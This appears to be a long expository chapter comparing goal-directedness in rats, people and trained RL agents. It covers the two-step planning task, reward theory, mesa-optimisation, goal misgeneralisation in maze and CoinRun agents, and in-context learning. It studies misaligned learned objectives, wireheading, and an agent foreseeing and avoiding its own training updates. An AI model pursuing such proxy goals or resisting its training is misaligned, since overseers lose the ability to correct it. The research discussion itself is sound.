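As with thirst in the earlier example, we can describe an animal's varying taste for food as a changing standard or as a fixed function that includes the state of the body. The choice is partly a matter of description. For example, one gambler might play three slot machines whose odds change without warning. He faces the same learning problem as a gambler whose machines always give food, company and rest, but whose own needs change without his noticing.

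Describing the rats' objective as fixed is useful if the same bodily state brings back the same preferences. The sodium results come close to meeting this condition. When the rats' sodium recovered, the salt lever stopped attracting them, even though they had not tasted the strong solution again. In the rats that Papageorgiou and colleagues studied, dopamine responses to the signals also returned to their old pattern as soon as the animals were back in their usual state of mild hunger. However, the salt lever regained only part of its repulsiveness. The rats had by then enjoyed salt while depleted, and that experience may have had a lasting effect that a fixed rule about sodium would not predict.

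Drugs can change the rule itself. According to Zhang and colleagues, repeated use of drugs such as cocaine can leave dopamine systems over-responsive for a long time. Signals for the drug then make the user want it more, even though the user has learned nothing new about it and may no longer expect to enjoy it.

Millidge calls the daily cycle of wanting, eating and losing interest a *hedonic loop*, and draws a lesson from it for AI. The hypothalamus, a small region that monitors the body, changes what a much larger learned system pursues without retraining it. If artificial agents worked this way, operators could adjust an agent's goals while it was running. Such drives are also bounded, because an animal gains nothing by going past its set point. A later section covers whether bounded drives would make an agent safer.

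### The four questions

The salt experiment measured how strongly each lever attracted the rats. A separate score for each lever is enough to explain the result, so the experiment does not establish that the rats compared options. In a free choice, a reward-bases agent would compare two sums, which is about as much comparison as a chess network does when it rates every legal move without looking further ahead. The agent does almost all of its computation in advance, while learning the forecasts, and only weights them when it decides. People can do considerably more than this, as the next section describes.

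The evidence that something inside the rats scores the levers is much stronger. An injection that changed the rats' need for sodium reversed their response to one lever but did not change their responses to the other two. The same machinery then worked toward a new objective, satisfying a taste for salt, as a chess program's machinery does when an experimenter reverses its scores.

That standard stays roughly fixed if the sodium level counts as part of the situation; otherwise it changes from day to day. Sensitisation by drugs changes the standard in either case.

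This experiment doesn't measure the value of comparison, because the rats got nothing for approaching the lever. In the worked example, a single-value learner needs 4 tastings before salt becomes attractive and 11 before it beats sugar, and reweighting makes those tastings unnecessary. This gain comes from storing the right forecasts beforehand, and an agent that searched no further would still miss the five units of salt at the fork.

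## People: planning, habit and shifting goals

A learner that never plans could have passed the salt test, because each lever led directly to one liquid. To separate planning from habit, an experiment needs at least two steps with an element of chance between them. Psychologists use a standard task of this kind with people.

### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, asked 17 people to play about 200 rounds of a game for money. Each round began with a choice between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A led to one screen (say, blue) 70% of the time and to another (pink) 30% of the time. Symbol B did the reverse. Each screen offered two further options, each with its own chance of paying out. Those chances drifted during the game, so players had to keep learning, but the 70:30 odds never changed.

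Suppose a player picks A, makes an unlikely move to the pink screen, chooses an option there and wins. A habit (model-free) learner strengthens whatever came before the win, so it picks A again. A planner knows that A rarely leads to pink, so if pink now looks better, it switches to B, which leads there more often.

To put numbers on this, let every estimate start at 0.5, and let each learner move its estimate a fifth of the way towards the result, which is 1 for a win. The habit learner now values A at 0.6 and B at 0.5. The planner raises only its estimate of the winning pink option, to 0.6, and then works out what each symbol is likely to lead to:

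A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The two learners also part ways after a loss that follows a rare transition.

| Last round | Habit learner leans towards | Planner leans towards |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | repeating | repeating |
| Rare screen, win | repeating | switching |
| Usual screen, loss | switching | switching |
| Rare screen, loss | switching | repeating |

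The players did some of each. A win made them likelier to repeat their first choice, as habit predicts, but less so when they had reached the screen by a rare transition, as planning predicts. Seven of the 17 clearly showed both influences, seven showed only habit and three only planning. Daw and colleagues then fitted a mixture to each person's choices:

value = w × (planner's value) + (1 − w) × (habit learner's value)

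The median w was 0.39. In the example, that gives about 0.57 for A and 0.53 for B, so a typical player would still lean towards A, but less than half as strongly as a pure habit learner.

Brain scans from the same experiment cast doubt on the idea that planning and habit depend on two separate systems. Activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, reflected both the habit learner's values and the planner's, and it reflected the planner's more strongly in people who planned more. This region is usually proposed as a model-free learner driven by dopamine. If it were one, its activity should have followed the habit learner's prediction errors and not depended on the structure of the game.

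### Load, practice and stored plans

Planning takes effort. *The Curse of Planning* (2013) reports that people rely more on model-free learning while doing a demanding second task. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, seems to contribute to planning. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* (2013), Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues disrupted a region of the right prefrontal cortex and found that people shifted towards habit.

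Practice makes planning much less vulnerable to distraction. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training* (Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2015), players had to remember two numbers during some rounds and say afterwards which had been larger, either in value or in printed size. On the first day this lowered w by 0.12. A separate group practised the two-step task for two days without distraction, and their w did not measurably fall when the number task was added on the third day. Practice may have less effect on how often people plan. *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* (2019) found that the mixture stayed about the same over repeated sessions.

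Economides and colleagues consider the possibility that a practised player works out the consequences of a win as soon as it happens, stores the new values of A and B, and merely looks them up in the next round. She would still be using a model of the game, but she would not be comparing futures when she chose. The two-step task would still class her as a planner, because it can show that someone used a model but not when they used it. There is some evidence that people do work out values in advance. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (2018) links the brain's reactivation of an earlier stage of a task, during rest, to people's later success in revising their choices.

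### Planners with the wrong model

A more basic objection is that the habit component of the mixture may not reflect habit. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) simulated agents that only planned, some of which had mistaken beliefs about the game. One type learned quickly from rounds with the usual transition (a learning rate of 0.8) and slowly from rounds with a rare one (0.2), as a person might if they thought rare transitions were flukes. If all its estimates start at 0.5, a win after the usual transition puts the option it chose ahead by 0.16, while a win after a rare transition puts the other option ahead by only 0.04. On average, winning therefore makes the agent more likely to repeat its choice, which the standard analysis classifies as habit.

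Hare and Feher da Silva also gave people better instructions. Players flew on magic carpets in one version and travelled by spaceship in another, and each story explained why they sometimes ended up in the wrong place. The odds were the same as in the original. The median w was 0.76 and 0.79 in the two versions, against 0.39 in the original study and 0.27 in a replication with 206 people. In the published paper, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), they conclude that well-instructed people show little if any simple model-free influence.

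That conclusion probably goes too far. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and Maia (2022) gave a simplified version of the task to 67 healthy volunteers and told them almost nothing about it. Their early choices followed the habit pattern, and models of planners with mistaken beliefs fitted those choices worse than the ordinary models did. After two further sessions, only 10 of the 67 were detectably planning. Explaining the task then increased planning sharply. The volunteers had learned some of the task's structure from the start, since they responded about a tenth of a second faster when the usual second step appeared, but they did not use this knowledge to choose. A psychologist who had measured only reaction times would have found that the volunteers had a model of the task, and might have wrongly inferred that they were using it to plan. Researchers who probe neural networks can make the same mistake.

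Habit-like learning also persists when people have good instructions. Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, had 504 people choose between coloured options whose left or right position was random. Everyone had to pass a quiz showing that they knew position was irrelevant, and half of them got the rules as a story about a wizard buying leaves. After a win, people were about four percentage points more likely to choose the same side again, even when both colours were new. The tendency cost people money, and it persisted in another group after three days of practice. Ben-Artzi and colleagues found the same tendency when they reanalysed data from a two-step task with story instructions.

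These studies suggest that people plan readily once they understand how a situation works, but seldom work out enough of its structure on their own. A simpler process continues to reinforce whatever they happened to do before a reward. The exact value of w is less informative than it seems, because it changes so much with the wording of the instructions.

### How brains look ahead

Much of the evidence on how a brain might simulate the future comes from the hippocampus, a structure important for memory and navigation. Many of its cells each fire when an animal is in a particular place. When a rat stops moving, these cells sometimes fire in rapid sequence, as if the rat were running along a path. Neuroscientists call this *replay*, although the sequences can include routes that the animal has never taken.

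Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, built an artificial recurrent network to test whether replay could serve as planning. A recurrent network has a short-term memory because it carries its internal state from one step to the next. The network moved through small mazes to find a hidden reward, then returned to it from random starting points. At each step of a 20-second game, it could either move, which took 400 milliseconds, or simulate a sequence of up to eight moves, which took 120 milliseconds. Its own policy chose the simulated moves, a learned model predicted where they would lead, and the network received the result as an extra input.

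After training, the network spent about 30% of its steps imagining runs. An imagined run that reached the goal made the network more likely to take that run's first move, and one that missed made it less likely to. When the researchers forced it to imagine more runs, up to 15, before setting off, it needed fewer moves to get back to the goal. Most of this benefit vanished when they withheld the results of the imagined runs, so the gain did not come simply from extra time to compute. The researchers had built in the ability to imagine, but the network learned through training when to use it and how to use the results.

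Ninety-four people played the same game and tended to pause longest where the network was most likely to simulate moves, such as at the start of a trial and far from the goal. The correlation was only 0.19, and it fell to 0.07 after controlling for distance from the goal. Recordings from rats in a similar maze matched the network more closely. The rats' replays mostly followed paths that the current walls allowed, and they passed through the goal more often than expected by chance. The rats were also more likely to take the first step of a replay if that replay reached the goal, and within a single pause, later replays reached it more often than earlier ones. The patterns that involved the goal disappeared when the rats did not know where it was.

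It remains unclear whether replay is planning, because a rat in these recordings that already intended to take the correct route might simply have replayed it. *The hippocampus as a generative model* (2026) reviews studies on both sides. In some, replay predicts where the animal goes next. But in a task that could separate past from future, replay favoured places where the rat had been rewarded before or had not been lately, and it did not match the next choice. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (2026) reproduces many of the findings with a model of memory that does no planning. In people, whether replay serves planning seems to depend on when it occurs. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found more replay of possible future paths before a choice when planning was more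 useful, but after the outcome, replay favoured paths that the person had not taken recently.

Interventions can settle more than correlations. *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers suppressed activity in rats' hippocampus while the rats waited in a start box before running to a buried reward. Rats trained to find the reward with a map-like sense of the arena then made more wrong choices, while rats trained to rely on directions relative to their own bodies did not. So hippocampal activity before the run affects the choice, at least in animals that use a map, but the experiment did not test replay separately from other hippocampal activity.

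*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* proposes that separate groups of neurons represent being in each place at each future step. Connections between the groups encode which places lead to which. Given a start and a goal, activity across all the groups settles into one consistent route. If this is right, a brain could optimise directly instead of trying out routes one at a time, so no sequence of candidates would be visible. However, the network receives inputs specifying which places will be rewarding and when, and referees raised the serious concern that working these out may already be most of the planning. The tests also covered only short routes.

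### What is the planning for?

An animal that keeps its salt, water and temperature near their ideal levels has a definite goal. A person who spends ten years trying to prove a theorem is harder to explain. The philosopher De Font-Reaulx (2026) points out in *Evidentialism about Reward* that reinforcement learning treats reward both as the signal that teaches the agent and as what the agent is ultimately trying to get. In people, the teaching signal must be simple enough to be innate, such as the taste of sugar. It is hard to find anything in people that fills both roles.

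If reward is the innate signal, then love and science are only roundabout ways of getting sugar, warmth and sex. The best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggers the signal directly, which writers on AI call *wireheading*. Most people regard that as a sickness and can resist milder forms of it when they reflect. If reward is instead achieving whatever a person wants for its own sake, it is no longer simple or innate, and we have to explain how people acquire such wants. Learning would be the natural explanation, but it requires a target, which the wants were supposed to provide.

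In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield start from the observation that the environment does not supply rewards. An apple's taste is just another sensation, and the animal has to decide what it is worth. They propose extending homeostatic reinforcement learning from the body to goals such as money, status or moral worth. In their view, people acquire set points for these goals too, and reward is progress towards those set points.

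This would make planning much easier. A student choosing a career cannot search every possible life for the one with the most reward. If she first settles on becoming a lawyer, she only has to work out what brings that closer, and in a few steps she can get from law school to the exam results she needs to studying tonight.

In an experiment that Juechems and Summerfield cite, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and were paid according to the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. Their choices depended on how many animals were on offer and which kind they were short of, and activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far each choice reduced the imbalance. The players earned money by keeping the numbers even, so the experiment doesn't show that balance had become a goal in itself. Juechems and Summerfield also admit that they do not know how people acquire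 their goals. They suspect that friends and advertising influence the process and that it is partly arbitrary.

De Font-Reaulx proposes separating the two jobs. On this view, reward signals are evidence about *basic value*, which the mind estimates and tries to maximise. De Font-Reaulx compares this to eyesight, where light on the retina helps a person judge how far away a tree is, but her judgment is about the tree. A label saying that a doughnut has 600 calories can make someone want it less, because the label is also evidence about basic value. Pressing the wirehead's button would produce misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, so a rational agent that understood this would not press it. Ordinary temporal-difference learning still arrives at the right values if the signal is correct on average, but it fails if the signal is systematically wrong, for instance if basic value lies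 in healthy eating and the signal rewards sugar.

On de Font-Reaulx's account, basic value never changes, and people only revise their estimates of it. That would give people a fixed objective, but it is hard to see what evidence could count against the claim. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in regulating motivation, so any change in what a person wants can be described as a change in her estimate. The account has difficulty with an addict whose cravings grow although he has learned nothing new about the drug. One can say that his estimate has become inaccurate, but that requires an independent way of knowing what he is estimating.

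### Getting used to things

*Hedonic adaptation* is people's tendency to get used to changes, so that a pay rise or a new house pleases them a great deal at first and much less later. People also adapt to misfortunes, though often incompletely. In a simple model, pleasure depends on the difference between what a person has and a reference level that drifts towards what they have. Juechems and Summerfield note that their framework allows for hedonic adaptation if the set point follows a running average of past experience.

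Suppose one person's pay rises from 50 to 60 (in thousands) and their reference level closes half the gap each year. Their extra pleasure is 10 at first, then 5, then 2.5. Someone whose pay falls from 70 to 60 starts at −10. A fixed utility function over external outcomes must give 60 the same value in all these cases, so it cannot describe how the two people feel. Adding the reference level as a variable makes the function fixed again but, as with thirst, this is informative only if we can predict how that level moves.

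People may adapt in this way without their goals changing. In temporal-difference learning, a reward that the agent fully expects produces no prediction error, yet the agent still values it and works for it. If momentary happiness resembles this error more than the value, people could adapt completely and still want what they wanted before. Few people who have got used to a higher salary would willingly give it up, so what people choose is better evidence about their objective than how they feel. But some choices seem to depend on a moving or local standard. Juechems and Summerfield cite a study of New York taxi drivers who tended to go home once they had earned a set amount, even on busy days when an extra hour would have paid unusually well.

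### Contraception and the comparison with evolution

Natural selection favours organisms that leave more descendants. It produced people, who can plan decades ahead, and many of them use that ability to avoid having children. Contraception often requires foresight, since a person takes a pill today to prevent a birth nine months later. She may understand evolution and still see no reason to leave more descendants.

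Human ancestors could not have evolved the goal of spreading their genes, because none of them knew what genes were. They instead evolved desires for sex, food, status and the company of children, which usually led to descendants in the conditions of the time. Contraception separates sex from reproduction, and people use it to have sex while pursuing many other things that children can get in the way of.

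Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution to illustrate how a mesa-optimiser's objective can differ from the one it was selected for. The example is strong evidence that this can happen, because a process that selected only for results produced capable planners that do not pursue its selection criterion. The difference became obvious only when circumstances changed. Human evolution is a single case, however, so we can't infer from it how often this happens.

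People disagree about how far the analogy with evolution applies to trained networks. Genes set up a brain and its innate drives, and the brain then learns for decades, whereas training adjusts a network's connections directly and may do so after every small batch of examples. Some critics therefore think that training a network is more like a person learning within one lifetime, with innate reward signals in place of the reward function. On that comparison, contraception looks less alarming, because people who use it are still pursuing something their brains reward. Engineers can also choose the training situations and add new ones when they notice a problem, which evolution could not do. A modern language model, unlike an early human, can also represent the criterion used to train it.

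These are good reasons not to infer a network's goals from human history, but the central point still holds. If every door in training is red, no training method, however precise, can distinguish an agent that seeks doors from one that seeks red things. Learning within a lifetime has a similar problem. A person whose brain has learned from reward signals all her life may still refuse to make those signals her aim, as she does if she declines to press the wirehead's button.

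### The four questions

People compare options before acting, at least some of the time. The planner's pattern in the two-step task is good evidence that they use a model, and their long pauses in unfamiliar mazes suggest that they often use it while deciding. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* builds on evidence that people who plan a route through a maze attend to only some of the obstacles, so even careful planning optimises over a simplified version of the problem.

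The brain scores options, since signals in the striatum and prefrontal cortex track their value. Nobody has found a single place in the brain that stores a person's objective, and theories of reward differ on what such a score would measure.

The standard for bodily needs is roughly fixed once we include the state of the body. But people also acquire new aims over a lifetime, such as pursuing a career, forming friendships or proving theorems. The only accounts that keep the standard fixed for these aims rely on a quantity nobody can yet measure separately.

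How much planning helps depends heavily on the task. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) points out that the original two-step game hardly rewarded planning, so a low planning weight (w) there may mean that people sensibly avoided the effort. In the simplified version that Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues used, people whose choices showed more planning won more often (a correlation of 0.41). *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) found that people learn to plan more in settings that demand it.

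## The maze agent: does training on reward create a desire for reward?

People learn from reward signals all their lives and can still refuse to make those signals their aim. An artificial agent may also not aim at reward, even though its training consists only of raising its reward. Whether it does depends on how reward acts on the network, which is easiest to see in the simplest training methods.

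### What one reward does to a network

Q-learning estimates what each action is worth. *Policy-gradient* methods, another kind of model-free reinforcement learning, adjust the policy directly. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and θ for the network's parameters. After the agent acts and receives a reward r, the parameters change by

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

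Here α is the learning rate and b is a *baseline*, usually an estimate of the agent's expected reward. The last term, the gradient, is the direction in parameter space that most quickly makes the chosen action more likely. The update therefore makes an action more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if its reward is below it.

A simple example is a policy with two actions, left and right, and one parameter for each. The probability of an action is proportional to e raised to its parameter. Both parameters start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. The agent goes left and gets a reward of 1, with a baseline of 0.5 and a learning rate of 1. The gradient is 0.5 for the left parameter and −0.5 for the right one. Multiplying these by the reward minus the baseline moves the parameters to 0.25 and −0.25. The probability of going left is now e^0.25 / (e^0.25 + e^−0.25),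 or about 62%. The same action and reward again would raise it to about 71%. In a task with many steps, the method weights each action by the reward that came after it.

Reward sets the size of this update and, together with the baseline, its direction. Reward is not an input to the policy. An agent in a maze receives a picture of the maze and produces probabilities for its next move, and it would behave the same way if someone deleted the reward function after training. The update also doesn't record why an action was good. If the cheese always lies in the corner, moving towards the cheese and moving towards the corner are the same moves and get the same reinforcement.

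The simplest policy-gradient method is REINFORCE. Many of the agents described below learned through PPO, a refinement that limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO takes its baseline from a *critic*, a learned value function that helps with training but does not choose actions.

### Turner's argument

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training on reward need not produce agents that value reward. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is a reward optimiser if it would rather have the button pressed while the rubbish stays on the floor than put the rubbish in the bin and have no one press the button.

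Each press of the button strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Even if the robot later learns that the button causes the updates, its training hasn't strengthened a tendency to press it. The robot may even have a reason to avoid the button. If it already cares about clearing rubbish and can foresee the effects of its own training, it would realise that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead.

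Turner disputes the common argument that training will produce reward optimisers because it selects for high reward. He argues that training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, like the colour of the red doors in the earlier example. Similarly, natural selection did not produce people who care mainly about leaving descendants.

Theorems also show that some reinforcement learning methods converge on the policy with the most reward, but these theorems assume that the agent explores thoroughly. In the real world, that would include dangerous actions such as taking drugs and walking off cliffs. An agent that never presses its reward button doesn't receive the reward that would reinforce pressing it.

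Turner accepts that reward can become a goal. He thinks some people care about it for its own sake, and he expects capable agents to care about it weakly. He also allows that varied training may favour this goal.

In a single task, reward is only one of many things that coincide with success. Across thousands of unrelated tasks, rubbish and red objects no longer consistently coincide with success, and reward is one of the few things that still do. In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE.

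### Cheese in the corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to find cheese in randomly generated mazes, always putting the cheese in the top right corner. When they put it elsewhere, the agent still found its way skilfully to the corner and ignored the cheese. They call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for. This differs from a loss of ability, such as bumping into walls.

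The researchers also trained versions of the agent with the cheese placed anywhere within a larger region at the top right. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the version with a five-by-five-square region. They kept 5,239 test mazes in which the cheese lay outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split at what they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes.

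The agent got the cheese 71.4% of the time, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to get the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner, and when it was close to the decision square, measured both in steps and in a straight line.

The straight-line distance is the interesting factor because an agent trying to collect reward quickly should care only about the number of steps. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby makes the agent pursue it. The evidence for this is weak. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the model's accuracy only to 81.7%, and the effect was absent or reversed in 4 of the 13 networks they compared.

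### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid whose cells correspond roughly to places in the maze. Mini and colleagues identified by eye 11 channels that had high values where the cheese was. They replaced those channels' activations with values from a different maze. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence behaviour mainly by carrying the cheese's location.

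The researchers could also steer the agent by raising a single activation out of 32,768, which often sent it past the real cheese to the matching place in the maze. This worked poorly for places far from the route to the top right corner. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

These edits change where the network registers cheese, which is closer to changing a belief than a goal. A chess program would also choose a different move if someone altered its record of where the enemy king stood, but changing its goal would require reversing the scores it gives to positions.

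Two further experiments bear more directly on the agent's goal. In the first, the researchers recorded the agent's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference while the agent ran. The agent sought the cheese much less, usually behaving as though the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference did not make it seek cheese more. In the second, they compared activations in mazes with and without an open path to the extreme top right. Adding this difference drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. If either difference controlled how much the agent valued something, one would expect adding and subtracting it to have opposite effects.

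An informal attempt to locate an objective in another trained network had a similar problem. The researcher assumed that if one change to the parameters pushed the network towards an objective, the opposite change would push it away. The retrained network showed no tendency to move away from the objective.

### One goal or several pulls?

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues "multiple context-dependent goals". This fits *shard theory*, which Turner and Quintin Pope developed to explain how values form. On this theory, reward builds up many separate influences on behaviour, or shards, each of which becomes active in situations like those in which it formed. Someone might have one shard that draws them to sweets they can see and another that draws them to their friends, without both maximising any single quantity.

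The maze results do not rule out a single goal. An agent with one objective might value both cheese and corners, and the statistical model that predicts the agent's choices is itself one fixed rule that adds up weighted distances. The steering results somewhat favour separate pulls towards cheese and corners, because subtracting the cheese direction and adding the corner direction at the same time produced both effects with little interference. But a single score with two terms could behave the same way, though no experiment here has found a part of the network that adds up the pulls and compares the totals.

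### The agent that ran right

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids monsters and pits to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

It still picks up many coins, because they often lie in its path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may simply reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters.

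The coin agent seems simpler than the maze agent, with one learned tendency instead of two, but that tendency might be to run right or to head for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right, past the wall, every time. But the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them.

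So the actor, which chooses moves, had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. Neither had learned to value the coin. A researcher who inferred the agent's objective from the critic, a natural place to look because it scores situations, would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level.

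### How the goal changes during training

The amount of variety needed depends on the task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in small grid mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. The agents kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of training levels.

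They show mathematically why rare exceptions may not help. Suppose rewards are scaled so that the best possible total is 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can therefore produce this agent, even though it may fail every level if the cheese is always elsewhere.

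As a remedy, they tested choosing training levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. A corner-seeking agent has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so it soon trains mostly on those. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods they tried succeeded when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese outside the corner. The approach needs a good estimate of the best possible reward. In a harder game with keys and chests, poor estimates made one such method do worse than ordinary training. The approach also needs levels that reveal the wrong goal to be available, and the reward function to be correct on those levels.

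An agent's goal can also change as training continues. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, used an open grid with the cheese in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and anywhere at all in the rest. Their agents typically passed through three stages:

1. moving up or left at random, wherever the cheese was
2. heading for the corner, and passing through the cheese if it lay on a shortest route
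3. going straight to the cheese

The researchers estimated the complexity of each policy with a measure that is low when many nearby settings of the parameters work equally well. The averages for the three stages were 28, 126 and 329. In their theory, an idealised learner that has seen n episodes prefers the policy with the lowest value of

n × regret + complexity × log n

The first term grows faster, so the learner starts with simple policies and moves to better ones as evidence builds up. If the corner-seeking policy has 0.1 more regret than the cheese-seeking one, and their complexities are 126 and 329, the learner switches to cheese-seeking after about 20,000 episodes. Stopping training earlier produces a corner-seeking agent, even though the reward function was correct throughout. The stages of real training occur in the predicted order, but how closely real training follows this idealised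 learner is an open question.

In a second paper on the same kind of agent, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) measured how each part of the network responded when a particular starting position became more common. Just after the agent began to go straight to the cheese, the network still handled positions differently if the old corner-seeking policy would have found the cheese anyway. The difference faded with further training, while the behaviour stayed almost the same.

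Most agents trained with the cheese placed evenly over the grid also handled one or two directions differently, though they never had a reason to prefer the corner. The asymmetry shows that agents with the same behaviour can differ internally, but it may be weak evidence of a leftover corner goal, or of goals in general.

### When reward does become the target

The writer gwern objects that Turner's argument confuses the training method with what it produces. A model-free method can train a network that itself learns to get reward. In gwern's example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which gives reward. A simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it after the experimenter moves the reward to the right one. A network that has memory, receives its past rewards as input, and has been trained through many swaps pulls the wrong lever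 a few times after a swap, then changes to the other one, with no further change to its parameters. The next section covers the evidence that networks learn to do this.

This objection refutes any general claim that policy-gradient training cannot produce agents that pursue reward. It applies less to the maze and coin agents, which had no memory and could not observe their rewards. The key feature of gwern's example is that the agent can observe reward, as the maze agent can observe cheese. A network that follows its reward readings would probably follow false ones too. But changing levers does not prove that the network plans, because a simple rule, "switch after five failures", would produce the same behaviour and would be amortised optimisation of reward.

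A second objection concerns agents that plan. If programmers give a planner a reward function and it searches for the actions that score highest, it optimises reward by design. A simple case is a program that generates many answers with a language model and returns the one that a reward model rates highest. Turner limits his claim to model-free methods, which excludes such systems. Many planners are intermediate cases that search only a few steps ahead and then rely on a learned value function. Such a planner pursues high predicted value, and the coin agent's critic shows how far those predictions can diverge from the reward.

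The maze and coin experiments establish the narrower claim that training on a reward function does not by itself make that function the agent's goal, because the agents gave up reward they were able to collect. The experiments are much weaker evidence about whether a more capable agent would come to value reward. None of these agents could have represented reward as something separate from cheese, coins and corners, and none faced the choice in Turner's definition, between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward.

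Agents that start out as language models differ from the maze agent because they are trained on text about reward and training before reinforcement learning begins. Turner left this case open in his 2022 essay, and in 2025 he accepted that training these agents on reward may well reinforce thoughts about reward. A later section examines whether it does.

### The four questions

It is unclear whether the maze agent compares options before it moves. It assigns a probability to each of five actions, and at a decision square it behaves as if drawn to both the cheese and the corner. That could result from two tendencies acting at once, without the network representing where either route leads. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

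Nobody has found a part of the maze network that scores options. The 11 channels record where the cheese is, not how good each option is, though changing them redirects the agent. The coin agent's critic produces scores, but another part of the agent chooses the moves, and its choices conflict with those scores.

After training, the parameters no longer change, so the rule that produces the agent's behaviour is fixed. Whether this amounts to a fixed goal depends on how we describe the goal, since the maze agent heads for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. During training the goal can change completely, as it did when the gridworld agents switched from seeking the corner to seeking the cheese.

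These experiments do not measure how much comparing options improves the agent's choices. To measure that, researchers would have to find a comparison inside the network and switch it off, or give the network more computing time before it acts and see whether its choices improve. Researchers have tried both with an agent that learned to play Sokoban.

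## Networks that learn new tasks without changing their weights

The maze agent stopped learning when its training ended, because its parameters, or *weights*, no longer changed and it had no memory. A network with a memory can keep learning after its weights are frozen, because what it has seen during the current run remains in its activations and affects what it does next. A recurrent network keeps this information in its internal state. A *transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, can use all its earlier input. If a prompt gives a language model three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model will usually translate it. Researchers call this *in-context learning*.

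Learning from examples usually means adjusting something to reduce an error, which is a form of optimisation. A network that learns in context might therefore contain an optimiser that nobody programmed. For one simple task, researchers have worked out exactly what that optimiser would look like.

### Gradient descent in an attention layer

A transformer represents each piece of its input, or *token*, as a list of numbers. Its *attention* layers move information between tokens. Each token gets a query, a key and a value, and the layer adds one token's value to another in proportion to how well the first token's key matches the second token's query. Standard transformers first pass these match scores through softmax, a function that makes them positive and scales them to sum to 1. *Linear* attention uses the raw scores.

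One linear attention layer is enough to perform a step of gradient descent, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. The task is to fit a line y = Wx to N example pairs and predict y for a new x. The squared error is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (W xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and a gradient step of size η changes W by

ΔW = (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − W xᵢ) xᵢ

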